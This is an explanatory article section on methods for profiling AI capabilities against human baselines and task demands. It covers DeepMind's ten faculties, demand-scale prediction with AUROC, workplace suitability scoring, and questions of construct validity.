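Speed counts for as much as reasoning in the AGI score. A person's reaction speed is evidence about their mind, but an AI system's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), therefore recommends measuring speed but leaves it out of its list of ten faculties. Eight of these are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

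They mainly criticise earlier efforts, including the AGI score, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to an AI system and to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The test questions should be private, so that no system can have trained on them, and an independent organisation should check the results. The profile then gives the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

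Nobody has to add these percentages together, so a zero stays visible. They are still easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but not of whole people. If people's scores on $n$ faculties are normally distributed and all correlate at 0.5, the share of people who are below the median on every one is

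$$\frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

A system at the median on all ten would therefore beat only about 9% of people at everything. Each of the other 91% would be better than the system at something, which might be what an employer hired them to do.

The method's main weakness is that it has no results yet. The profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Researchers also face an awkward choice between testing a model alone and testing it with its tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they admit that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Morris and colleagues' index compares the model alone with people who have no tools. The two approaches could produce quite different profiles of the same model, given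 how much a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

### Matching a system's levels to a task's demands

A test score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres helps predict their next jump, but knowing that they cleared 85% of the bars they attempted does not.

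Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to measure how demanding 16,108 test questions are. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (not required at all) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and working out what other people think, and five cover fields of knowledge. Another measures how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised common ones. The last measures how much work a question involves, because ten easy sums marked as one question are harder to get right than a single sum but take no more mathematical skill. A language model rated every question on every scale, and the researchers checked that its ratings agreed with those of people.

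They then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's level on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change these levels, whereas *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* describes the results of a factor analysis as valid only for the models and data that went into it.

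Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program on each model's past results and the ratings of the questions to predict whether the model would answer a given question correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

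| What was new to the program | AUROC | Typical error in the predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

These results are good, and on new tasks they are better than those of a language model that the researchers trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions (0.79). But accuracy falls as the questions become less familiar, which is when a user most needs a prediction. On new benchmarks it fell most for the reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in their collection, which had few combinations of some demands and too few extremely hard questions to challenge the best models. They may be right, but confirming this would require a larger collection.

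Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an announcement of the paper's publication in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 version of the paper gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on new questions from familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new tasks. If the 88% comes from the same analysis, it is an AUROC for familiar tasks, not an accuracy for new ones. The difference between the two measures matters because accuracy can be high without any skill at prediction. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.5.

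The ratings also help settle some arguments about what AI can do. Benchmarks described as tests of "reasoning" differ so much in their demands that, according to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one and below 15% on another. People who cite different benchmarks can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model can reason.

The method will miss failures whose cause is not on the list. Counting the r's in "strawberry" demands almost nothing on any of the 18 scales, because the difficulty comes from how a tokenizer splits the word. The statistical program could learn that a model sometimes fails undemanding questions, but it couldn't distinguish this question from the thousands of others that have the same ratings and that the model answers correctly. The car-wash question would probably present the same problem.

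### From a profile to a job

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues used a similar method to ask which work suits AI. They rated 19,535 questions and estimated the levels of six Google and OpenAI models on eight groups of abilities. They also surveyed 410 employees in jobs ranging from warehouse work to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they imagined building a "robot helper", picked the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities.

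If $w_k$ is the share of points for ability $k$ and $c_k$ is the logarithm of a model's level on it, the model's suitability for an activity, also on a logarithmic scale, is

$$\log S = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

The six models had very similar profiles. On average they were strongest in general knowledge (5.6 on the logarithmic scale) and weakest in object permanence, which includes keeping track of things out of sight (0.3). Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, and the order of the others hardly changed between activities. A company that only wanted to choose among these six could have used a single overall score.

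The profiles were more useful for choosing which work to hand over to AI. At one company, where 35 employees took part, communicating and researching looked like the best candidates. Problem solving and using a computer mattered just as much to the staff, but most of the six models couldn't do them.

The weakness of this method is the points that employees assign. They show how important an ability is to a job, not how much of it the job requires, so the result is a ranking and not a chance of success. People are also poor judges of what their own work requires. The employees seldom chose object permanence, probably because they use it without noticing, as Marvin Minsky would have predicted. If it received 2% of the points for some activity, raising a model's score on that ability from 0.3 to 5.6 would raise its suitability by only about 0.1, on a scale where the six models ran from about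 1.7 to 4.6. A stock-keeping system that lost track of every box it couldn't see would therefore get nearly the same score as one that tracked them all.

Prunty and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They recommend using their scores to decide what to try first, much as an employer might use an aptitude test to shortlist applicants but not to replace a trial period.

### Whether human tests fit machines

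The jaggedness index, the AGI score and Google DeepMind's ten faculties all compare AI systems with people, and the last two also take their list of abilities from research on people. Such a list leaves out anything that no person can do. Nobody has designed an intelligence test that asks people to read a thousand contracts and find every pair of clauses that conflict, because everyone would fail it. If everyone failed, the human standard deviation would be zero and the formula for $z_i$ would divide by zero. With Morris and colleagues' limit, the score would be 3, the same as for a person in about the top 0.1%. Morris and colleagues warn that lists of human abilities can become an "anthropomorphization trap" that leads people to overlook important non-human skills, and Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have mental processes that people lack.

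A more basic problem is whether a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns explains that psychologists check this by comparing the rankings that different tests produce. Two mathematics tests should rank test-takers similarly, and more similarly than a mathematics test and a history test do. If every test correlates equally with every other, there is no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

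Human tests have passed many such checks, but only with human test-takers. AI models are harder to check because greater size raises nearly all their scores together. Developers may also release only the models that do well in their own tests, and the set of models changes within months. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort their 12 benchmarks into human abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but Kearns reports that this grouping did not fit the data acceptably. Ilić and Gignac ended up with a general factor and one other, which mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. A separate score for each human ability therefore needs its own evidence. The result doesn't prove that the human categories are wrong for AI, since nobody had designed those benchmarks to separate them.

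A model may pass a human test in a different way than a person would. Prunty and colleagues give the example of tests of whether someone can work out what another person believes. A model may pass these by matching the question to similar ones in its training data, in which case it may not succeed in an unfamiliar situation.

The best available check on a supposed ability is whether it predicts results on tests that were not used to measure it. Kearns's estimates of ability, which account for model size separately, predicted performance on new benchmarks better than an earlier method did. Zhou and colleagues' scales pass the same kind of check, though less well when an entire benchmark is new. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. The ten faculties cannot be checked this way until someone has measured a real system on them.

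Despite the objections, there is a good reason to measure AI systems against people: we judge usefulness and harm by human standards anyway. An employer wants to know whether a system does the job better than the staff. A government worried about uplift wants to know how much more a person can do with the system than without it. Passwords, exams and security guards exist to stop people, so a system that is better than people at getting past them is dangerous. Morris and colleagues choose a human baseline largely because many safety concerns depend on differences between people and models.

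This reply justifies measuring AI against human performance, but not using a human list of abilities. Researchers found that AI raised more money than professional canvassers, and they made that comparison without assuming anything about how a human mind divides up its work. The right comparison group also depends on the question. To judge whether AI could attack a bank's network, researchers should compare it with expert programmers, but to judge whether it helps a beginner make a weapon, they should compare beginners who have AI with beginners who don't.

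Comparing AI systems with people task by task is hard because there are so many tasks. One European catalogue of work skills has about 14,000 entries, and nobody can test a new model on all of them before the next one replaces it. Abilities and demand levels can be used to predict the results of tests that no one has time to run. A company can check how far to trust these predictions by writing down what a model's ability profile implies for 50 of its own tasks and then testing the model on them.
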